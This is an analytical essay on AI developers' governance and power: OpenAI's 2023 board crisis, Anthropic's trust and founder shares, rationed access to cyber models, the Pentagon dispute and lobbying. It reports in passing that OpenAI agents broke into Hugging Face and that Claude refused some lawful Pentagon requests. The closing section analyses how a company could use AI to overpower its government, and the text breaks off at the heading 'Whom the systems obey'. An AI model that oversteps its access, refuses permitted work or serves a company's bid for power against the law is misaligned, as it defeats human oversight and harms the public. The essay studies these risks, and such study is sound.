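On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nobody seriously disputed their legal right to do so. But *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of the same work there.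 The board could keep Altman out only if it accepted losing nearly all the company's staff. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and that deal would probably have collapsed with the company. Their threat is therefore poor evidence about whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, though it strongly indicates who had the power to decide.

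The directors' own mistakes probably contributed. They gave the staff almost no explanation and had no permanent successor ready. A better-prepared board might have persuaded enough employees to stay, so the episode does not prove that every such board would fail. But it shows that a board needs the support of the people who could rebuild the company somewhere else. That condition is harder to meet in AI than in most industries because so much of a developer's value lies in what its researchers know.

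Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose paper Gioino describes, think the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The board members who cared most about safety are gone, several leading safety researchers have left, and Altman is still in charge. Fried and Reiter compare this with what happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. US states sold Unilever holdings, and its shares fell by more than a fifth over six months, though perhaps not only for that reason. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent.

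Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their count apparently excludes the European foundations that control large businesses. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, has about three-quarters of the votes in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. In late 2025 it replaced most of the company's board after a dispute over how quickly the board should change, though the dispute was more about business than mission. The foundation probably prevailed more easily because a drug company depends on patents and factories, which, unlike employees, can't leave for a competitor.

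### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's management next wanted a structure that would be easier to finance. It proposed ending the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove every director and received about 26% of the shares, then worth roughly $130 billion.

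The Delaware attorney general published the conditions in a *Statement of No Objection*. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can require precautions and stop a release.

These are substantial powers, but the people who hold them are not very independent of the company. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so if the board approved a reckless release, mostly the same people would decide whether to dismiss themselves. The Foundation also loses money when the company does badly. At the 2025 valuation, each 10% fall in the share price would have cost it $13 billion. It intended to give that money away, so a conscientious trustee might see the potential loss as a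 good reason not to delay a product.

Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the board was in 2023. He doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades and under future directors. OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, which upset its critics. Fried considers this unimportant because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to look after safety.

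Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, tried to undo the change in court. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. He also had a commercial interest in the case because he owned a competing developer. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026. The verdict left the 2025 structure in place, and the attorneys general remain its main outside enforcers.

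OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It ruled out a 2026 listing on safety grounds, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), and Altman called it an "ill-advised moment" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

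Fried suspects that if the structure makes it hard to get a good price, OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms. Anthropic's experience would make that request harder to justify, because its shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offering price, even though the buyers got almost no say in how the company is run.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's listing, describes its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Two unusual shares determine who interprets that purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including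 the election of the other three directors.

The founders' share gives them firmer control than ten-vote shares would, because it carries 50.1% of the votes however much new stock Anthropic sells. Amodei owns only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes for any founder taking a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% and still help direct the controlling vote.

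According to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven founders can direct that vote. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the split among public shareholders. This differs from SpaceX, where one man decides. But the seven have worked together for years, and two are brother and sister, so outsiders shouldn't count on them to restrain one another. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest investors, hold mainly non-voting shares, which limits what they can demand through a vote.

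The Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. But the four directors it elects could outvote the other three and dismiss him, and the Trust could replace any of the four who refused. That would be a powerful check if the Trust fills its seats and nobody can overrule it.

The Trust has not always filled its board seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026). During that time the Trust's directors made up three of six, and the charter let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He would presumably have had a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but might not have had one in a vote on releasing a model. So for about five months the Trust lacked the working majority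 that was its main purpose.

It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. Before the filing became public, Fried described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of investors end the Trust. loops found no such provision in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Mowshowitz, who read the later filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. (Employees other than the founders have their own class of shares, which votes only on certain matters.)

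If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's own rules allow something like the outcome of OpenAI's crisis. A chief executive with the support of the founders and staff could defeat the trustees without anyone having to threaten to resign. Fried sees an advantage in this limit, because trustees who can lose their positions will push the company in a certain direction without going too far. But avoiding a catastrophe might require the company to give up a great deal of money, and trustees would be least able to insist on a precaution when it cost investors and staff the most.

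The Trust is therefore likely to matter most when the founders disagree or the staff have lost confidence in the chief executive. It also has more to contribute on some subjects than others. In October its four members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. None had worked mainly in AI safety, and Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so they could appoint AI safety specialists, but nobody outside the Trust can make them do so.

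The board has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on its nominating committee. The exemption exists for companies with a dominant owner, and here it lets an executive help choose the directors who are supposed to supervise management.

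### What if shareholders want more than profit?

Protecting a mission from investors makes sense only if investors would damage it. Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that companies should make money within the rules and let shareholders spend it on whatever causes they like. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if repairing a harm costs no more than preventing it. If a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river that costs $10 million to clean, shareholders who care about the river would rather give up the $1 million. This argument applies strongly to frontier AI because shareholders could not use their dividends to undo a catastrophe.

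Suppose 1,000 people each own one share of a company. A riskier policy would raise the value of each share from 100 to 110 but do an expected 30,000 worth of harm to outsiders. Each shareholder cares about a stranger's loss only a thousandth as much as their own. A shareholder whose vote might decide the matter would gain 10 from the policy but give the harm a weight of 30,000 × 0.001 = 30, and so votes against it. Even weak concern for others is enough here, because each voter receives a tiny part of the profit but could prevent all of the harm.

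Suppose a bidder who wants the riskier policy offers 105 for every share and, if it gains control, will force out the remaining shareholders at the same price. A shareholder who sells gets 105 whatever happens, while one who refuses gets 105 if the bid succeeds and keeps a share worth 100 if it fails. One shareholder's sale is very unlikely to change the result, so almost everyone sells, the bidder takes over, and the company adopts a policy that the same shareholders would have voted down. Hart and Zingales call this kind of shift "amoral drift".

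Fiduciary rules, the legal duties that directors owe to the company and its shareholders, can also work against a public purpose. When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, they generally have to seek the best price. In a 2010 case between eBay and the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, a Delaware court held that the founders could not use a takeover defence to protect a community service mission at the expense of shareholder value. Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom to refuse a sale of control.

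Control by a nonprofit or trust is stronger protection against a takeover, because a bidder can't gain control by buying out individual shareholders if shareholders don't choose the directors. In February 2025 a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused. Anthropic's two special shares make a hostile takeover practically impossible for now.

Hart and Zingales would counter the drift by letting shareholders vote on broad questions of company policy. But according to Anthropic's filing, as Lichtenberg quotes it, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The share structure that stops a reckless bidder therefore also leaves shareholders who want more caution with little power. How much the public loses depends on who would have voted. Fund managers cast many of the votes, and many people whom AI could harm own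 no shares. Selling shares to more of the world, as Bostrom proposes, would give more of these people a say, but only if their votes could affect the outcome.

### The price of protection from investors

Anthropic made reasonable use of its freedom from investors when it decided not to build image and video generators, which might have sold well, to free compute for research and safety. The company describes this decision in its filing and warns that such choices may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a copy of a Reuters report. Forgoing a product can be good business as well as good ethics, but investors with voting control might have forced the company to build the generators.

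Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has long had the same freedom, with worse results. For years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims on that subject. Those shareholders might have lost even if all shares had carried equal votes, since many investors enjoyed the profits, but Zuckerberg's voting majority meant he didn't need other shareholders' support.

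Whether protecting a company's leader from investors is worthwhile depends on how likely the leader is to be more careful than they would be. Suppose protection prevents 10 units of harm when the leader is more careful and adds 30 when the leader is more reckless. If p is the chance that the leader is more careful, protection is worthwhile only when 10p is more than 30(1 − p), so p must be above 75%. The 30 is invented, but a reckless leader of a frontier developer could plausibly do more harm than a careful one could prevent, since a careful leader can't stop competitors from releasing something dangerous.

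A company is more likely to keep to its public purpose if a trust can actually dismiss the chief executive, because the trust would protect the company from investors while keeping its leader accountable. Anthropic's structure does this in part, and SpaceX's isn't designed to. OpenAI's would do it if more of the Foundation's directors had no role in the company.

Voting control has practical limits, just as the power to dismiss does. In 2017 large investors pressed Travis Kalanick to resign as chief executive of Uber, and he did, although he and his allies had a majority of the votes. A leader who will soon need more money has to listen to the people who might provide it. Anthropic may be less vulnerable to investor pressure for a while, since its cash and short-term investments at the end of September were nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases falling due within a year,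 according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). But its later commitments are far larger, so before long it will need either much higher revenue or investors' goodwill. Staff can also leave at any time, and that power, which once rescued a popular leader, could restrain a bad one at Anthropic if employees are worried enough.

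Investors don't seem to mind founder control. The finance professor Jay Ritter, whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with unusually promising companies can demand more control, which may explain much of the gap. These returns also measure only how shareholders did while most founders were still near the height of their abilities.

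Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control becomes more costly with time, as the founder's early advantages fade and their stake often shrinks. They recommend that founder control end after a fixed number of years unless the other shareholders vote to extend it. Anthropic's rule instead depends on how many founders remain in the company that holds their share. If there are fewer than three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Founders' successors count towards the three, according to the Reuters report.

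Once the share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden change of control harder. The Trust's own share has no expiry date. Anthropic's founders could therefore keep their majority for decades if they stay, and people they have not yet chosen could keep it for longer.

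## What power do AI companies already hold over others?

Whoever controls a frontier developer makes decisions that bind people who have no vote in the company. Much of this power is the ordinary power of a supplier to choose its customers and set its terms. But a customer turned away by one bakery can go to another, while an electric utility that can't get the best tool for finding flaws in its software may have only one other supplier to ask, or none.

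### Who gets the strongest models

By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. Attackers could have used it to find such flaws too, so Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

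Anthropic picked these organisations itself. They included Amazon and Google, its largest investors, though almost anyone would have chosen those two because they run so much of the world's cloud computing. In June Anthropic added about 150 more. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the criterion was how much damage an attack on an organisation's software could do. For most of the new partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

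That is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but a small town's water company would fail the test even if it badly needed help. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need such capabilities. By June it had chosen roughly 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that total.

The government had some influence over the list. In the spring, White House officials told Anthropic that they opposed a plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough compute. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that compute was not a constraint, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. The June expansion, which followed more talks with the government, was about twice the size of the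 one officials had opposed.

Since October, organisations have been able to apply for Mythos models through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work. Companies that want to test systems by attacking them must provide evidence, such as having certified testers, and run background checks. For the top tier, which covers power grids and payment systems between banks, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the published rules don't include an appeal to anyone outside the company.

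OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for computer security on the company's own scale. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the strongest features at first. OpenAI told reporters that these testers were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). The company said wider access for defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

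That wider access has turned out to be limited. Under OpenAI's current rules, Astra refuses fewer security requests from a Daybreak Blue user only if the user's organisation also has approval for a higher tier, Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI judges applicants on their identity, the risks, the intended use and their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves it a lot of discretion. Again, the rules describe no outside appeal. Even Daybreak Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a newer and stronger model.

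According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their complaint is plausible, because if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind the frontier, an attacker has to wait only that long for a model as good as the one a defender was refused.

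Restricting these models is easy to defend, since a tool that breaks into hospitals shouldn't be on open sale, but letting the seller alone decide who may have it is harder to justify. An American doctor who can't get a licence usually receives reasons and can challenge the medical board in court, while a security researcher whom both OpenAI and Anthropic turn down can only apply again.

### The dispute over military uses

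The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That July, the department and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract. In September 2025 the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

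Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military, not private firms, makes operational decisions, and said his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The Pentagon worried that Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it. PJ Media's opinion piece *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) notes that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Those refusals seem to have had little to do with Amodei's two exceptions, but they made the Pentagon's worry more credible.

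On 4 March 2026, after the talks collapsed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Defence contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their military work. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, Anthropic was the first American company to receive this label. It sued on 9 March and had to fight two cases because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

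| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
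| Latest status | Ruling still in effect in late September | Request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its criticism. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions but were applying a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised. He didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but he held that the label depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

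Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" more broadly than Congress intended. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. That is probably an overstatement, since the department must still show a security risk. But the ruling does apply well beyond AI, because many software suppliers can alter their products remotely.

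Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has urged the court not to. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude for military work, but the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using it.

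Anthropic could afford to refuse because the $200 million contract was worth only about 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. It also had a model that the government badly wanted, which helped it more than any court did that spring. Within about six weeks of the designation, Amodei was at the White House discussing how the administration could get wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported that officials were drafting guidance to let agencies work around the designation.

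This leverage depended on Mythos being better than the alternatives. The Pentagon could still buy ordinary AI services elsewhere, and OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks just as Anthropic's talks broke down. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that governments will prefer open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them. Grogan is right about withdrawal, but the leading open-weight model for computer security in October was Chinese, and the Pentagon is unlikely to trust it.

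The government's leverage works faster than a company's legal challenge. The directive that led Anthropic to shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. Its customers lost access in a day, whereas its challenge to the March designation took five months to produce the August ruling.

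In the same statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive fell well short of that standard. The companies' own decisions about who gets their strongest models do too, though a refused applicant usually loses less than a company that has to shut off a product overnight.

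### Customers who depend on a competitor

Thousands of companies build products on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which also sell their own products. In June 2025 the makers of Windsurf, a programming tool, said that Anthropic had cut most of their direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic also had a competing tool, Claude Code. OpenAI's deal fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

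Few companies would willingly supply a rival's subsidiary, so Anthropic's decision was commercially normal. But Windsurf's customers lost the service because OpenAI was expected to buy the company, and the sale never happened.

A supplier can also undercut a customer while continuing to supply it. Suppose a software firm pays 60 per user for a model, spends 30 on its own work and charges 100, which leaves a profit of 10. The model costs its developer 20 per user to run. If the developer launches a similar product, also spends 30 on it and charges 85, it earns 35 per user. The software firm would lose 5 per user at that price.

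The developer has a reason not to squeeze the software firm, though. It was already earning 60 − 20 = 40 from each of the firm's users, so it earns 5 less from each one it takes at a price of 85. The squeeze pays only if the software firm leaves the market and the developer can then raise its price to, say, 100 and earn 50 per user. If the firm can switch to another developer's model, it doesn't have to leave. Dependence is therefore most serious where few models are suitable.

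OpenAI and Anthropic now sell computer security products, and they also decide whether other security firms may build on their less restricted models. OpenAI counts on defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, and Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans code for flaws. A firm that wants to build on Anthropic's less restricted models needs separate approval for each product or service. It has to describe what the product does and who uses it, and so reveal those details to a potential competitor. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let the firm's customers write their own instructions to the model. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak access to be used in any customer-facing product and directs firms that want to build such products to a separate partner programme.

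These rules have a good safety reason, since without them anyone the developer had refused could get access through a reseller. They also protect the developer's own products. Outsiders could get some evidence of which motive matters more by checking whether those products offer capabilities that the developer denies to other companies' products. In June, Claude Security used models that were on general sale, which counts in Anthropic's favour.

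### Lobbying and election money

In mandatory disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million that year.

Election spending is larger. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched one called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes state AI laws that it considers too strict. Election filings show that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million of their own money in 2025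 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump.

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for frontier developers. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and an allied committee then spent money to help Bores. A campaign like the one against him can deter legislators in other states from sponsoring such bills even if its target wins, because they have seen that they might be targeted too.

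These sums are tiny for the companies. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $20 million on compute and infrastructure about every four and a half hours. It could spend many times more on politics without its investors noticing, so its restraint depends more on choice and fear of a backlash than on cost.

The AI industry funds both sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate frontier AI, so it hasn't simply bought the policy it wants. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future disagree, and voters may benefit from hearing their arguments. But both want frontier AI built, and people who don't want it built have no donor of comparable size.

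### Did anyone agree to this?

Amodei has accepted that nobody elected him. The objection behind that remark rests on a broader premise, that one person may not impose a serious risk on another without consent. Some developers say their technology could cause a catastrophe, which would harm people who never used it and have had no chance to agree or refuse.

The premise is more reasonable if it requires that people have a say in the rules under which others put them at risk, not that they consent to each risk. Requiring consent to each risk would forbid most ordinary activities, including driving. Pedestrians don't consent to the risk from each driver, but they can vote out the legislators who set speed limits and decide who gets a licence. Developers still make most of the comparable decisions about frontier AI.

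Companies have sometimes asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They cast more than 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. This was a serious attempt to learn how people want an AI system to behave, but participants could not vote on whether to build it or how quickly.

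Their answer to that question might have been unwelcome. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and people often answer differently when a question mentions what they would give up. Still, a majority that large is a reason to ask the question, with more careful wording.

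A common reply is that hundreds of millions of people choose to use these systems. Their choice is good evidence that they find them useful. But a customer who pays for help with a spreadsheet isn't agreeing to let the developer put her neighbour at risk, and she couldn't consent for her neighbour anyway.

Defenders of the companies can point out that existing law applies to them. Courts can make a developer pay for harm, and prosecutors can charge people who use a model to commit crimes. These laws give the public some say, since legislators wrote them. But they are enforced mainly after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

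Elected governments could also intervene, but their inaction amounts to permission only if legislators know what they are permitting and are free to refuse. The June directive showed that governments have the power to act, and members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. But the companies hold much of the relevant information, and they and their executives help pay for election campaigns. Permission from the US government, which is best placed to act, would also do little for the 96% of the world's people who aren't American and can't vote in its elections.

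A different kind of reply, drawn from the Pentagon dispute, is that a company's refusal can protect citizens from their own state. If a government wants to use AI for surveillance that the law doesn't yet address, a supplier's refusal may be the only obstacle for a while. A company can decline a contract without anyone's consent, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet.

How well a supplier's refusal protects citizens depends on what the other suppliers do. Suppose a government needs only one willing supplier, and each supplier has an independent 50% chance of refusing. If there is only one supplier, the project is blocked half the time, but if there are three, they all refuse only 12.5% of the time. The real chance may be lower still, because suppliers that see the government blacklist the first one to refuse have good reason to agree.

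Competition protects customers from an AI developer, but it also makes it less likely that the developer can protect them from the state, because a government that one company refuses can turn to another. A company without rivals could refuse effectively, but it could just as easily block something that most citizens wanted their government to do.

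## Could an AI company overpower its government?

In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to shut off its best models, and Anthropic did so within a day. A week earlier Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, had asked in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) whether a company might one day be able to ignore its government. She argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from other people's AI, just as police need cars because criminals have them. Software companies already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to catch automated fraud, and armies may need it to stop drones. If one company's AI became far better than everyone else's, others could adequately defend themselves against it only by using that company's product.

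Cotra doesn't accuse any company of planning to seize power. For a company to succeed, five things would have to happen:

- AI systems speed up AI research enormously.
- A lead of a few months becomes a very large lead in capability.
- The state depends on the leading company's systems or can't match them.
- Those systems obey the company's leaders rather than the law.
- Nobody stops the leaders in time.

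If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has a 3% chance. At 80% a step, the chance is 33%. People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

### How three months could become a large lead

Suppose two companies make the same progress, but one is three months behind. Let capability mean how much useful work a company's AI can do on one chip, and suppose it doubles every d months. The leader's AI is then more capable by a factor of

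2^(3/d).

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| Half a month | 64 times |

The follower is three months behind in every row, but the same delay costs it far more when progress is fast.

A large advantage per chip could also make up for a small share of the world's chips. OpenAI used perhaps 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with 10% of the compute gets as much work from each chip as everyone else, it has 10% of the world's AI labour. If it gets eight times as much, it has 47%, and at 64 times it has 88%. But if the leader's progress levelled off, its rival would catch up three months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

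The biggest unknown is how much research can speed up. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI takes over AI research (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He was speaking only for himself and mainly warning that AI systems might try to overthrow a government for their own ends. But systems capable of that could presumably also do it for a company's leaders if the systems obeyed them.

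Some research steps, such as long training runs, may be hard to speed up. If these take up a fifth of research time, even infinitely fast AI researchers would make progress only five times as fast. If AI capability had been doubling every 12 months, it would then double every 2.4 months, and a three-month lead would make the leader's AI about 2.4 times as capable as its rival's. That would be a great commercial advantage, but hardly enough to defeat a state. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a similar possibility in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments adapt easily.

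The leading companies' models are currently close in capability. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index and trailed it by three points on another index. This is reassuring for now, but Cotra already assumes that the leaders are only months apart, and her argument depends on how many months. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 1.4 times as capable as a rival two weeks behind and eight times as capable as one three months behind.

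Comparisons of released models can also understate a company's lead, because companies use some of their best systems internally first, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with its mathematics model. A company that is far ahead might therefore appear no more advanced than its rivals for some time.

### What the government still controls

A state has much stronger means of coercion than any AI developer. Data centres are large buildings with known addresses, and they need a lot of electricity, which a government can cut off. It can also freeze a company's bank accounts and arrest its executives. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so a government could order the owners to switch it off.

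Cotra replies that a company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons quickly. AI might well speed up the design work, but someone would still have to obtain materials, build factories and produce the weapons in quantity. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and an AI workforce could reduce the number of people a company had to persuade to help. But the company would have to hide its factories from the government, without the state protection that helped keep the Manhattan Project secret.

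A technology company reaches the "tech company singularity" when it becomes able to lead the world in essentially any industry, including arms, within about a year of deciding to. A company that had this ability but held back for fear of regulators would still qualify. But even this company would need about a year to build up an arms business, which gives its government time to notice. To defeat a state that was paying attention, it would have to be much faster than the definition requires.

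A company could more plausibly gain power over its government if the government depended on its AI. If the police, the army and the tax office all ran on one company's AI, the government could still cut off the electricity, but doing so would disable the government too. The United States already depends on AI developers to some extent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. The military evidently found Claude hard to replace at once, yet officials still felt free to punish Anthropic, partly because other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon. The Pentagon would not have that option if one company dominated the market.

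A government could also insist on holding its own copy of any model it relies on, so that the company could not withdraw the model in a crisis. The copy would be little help, though, if the model were loyal to the company.

### Whom the systems obey

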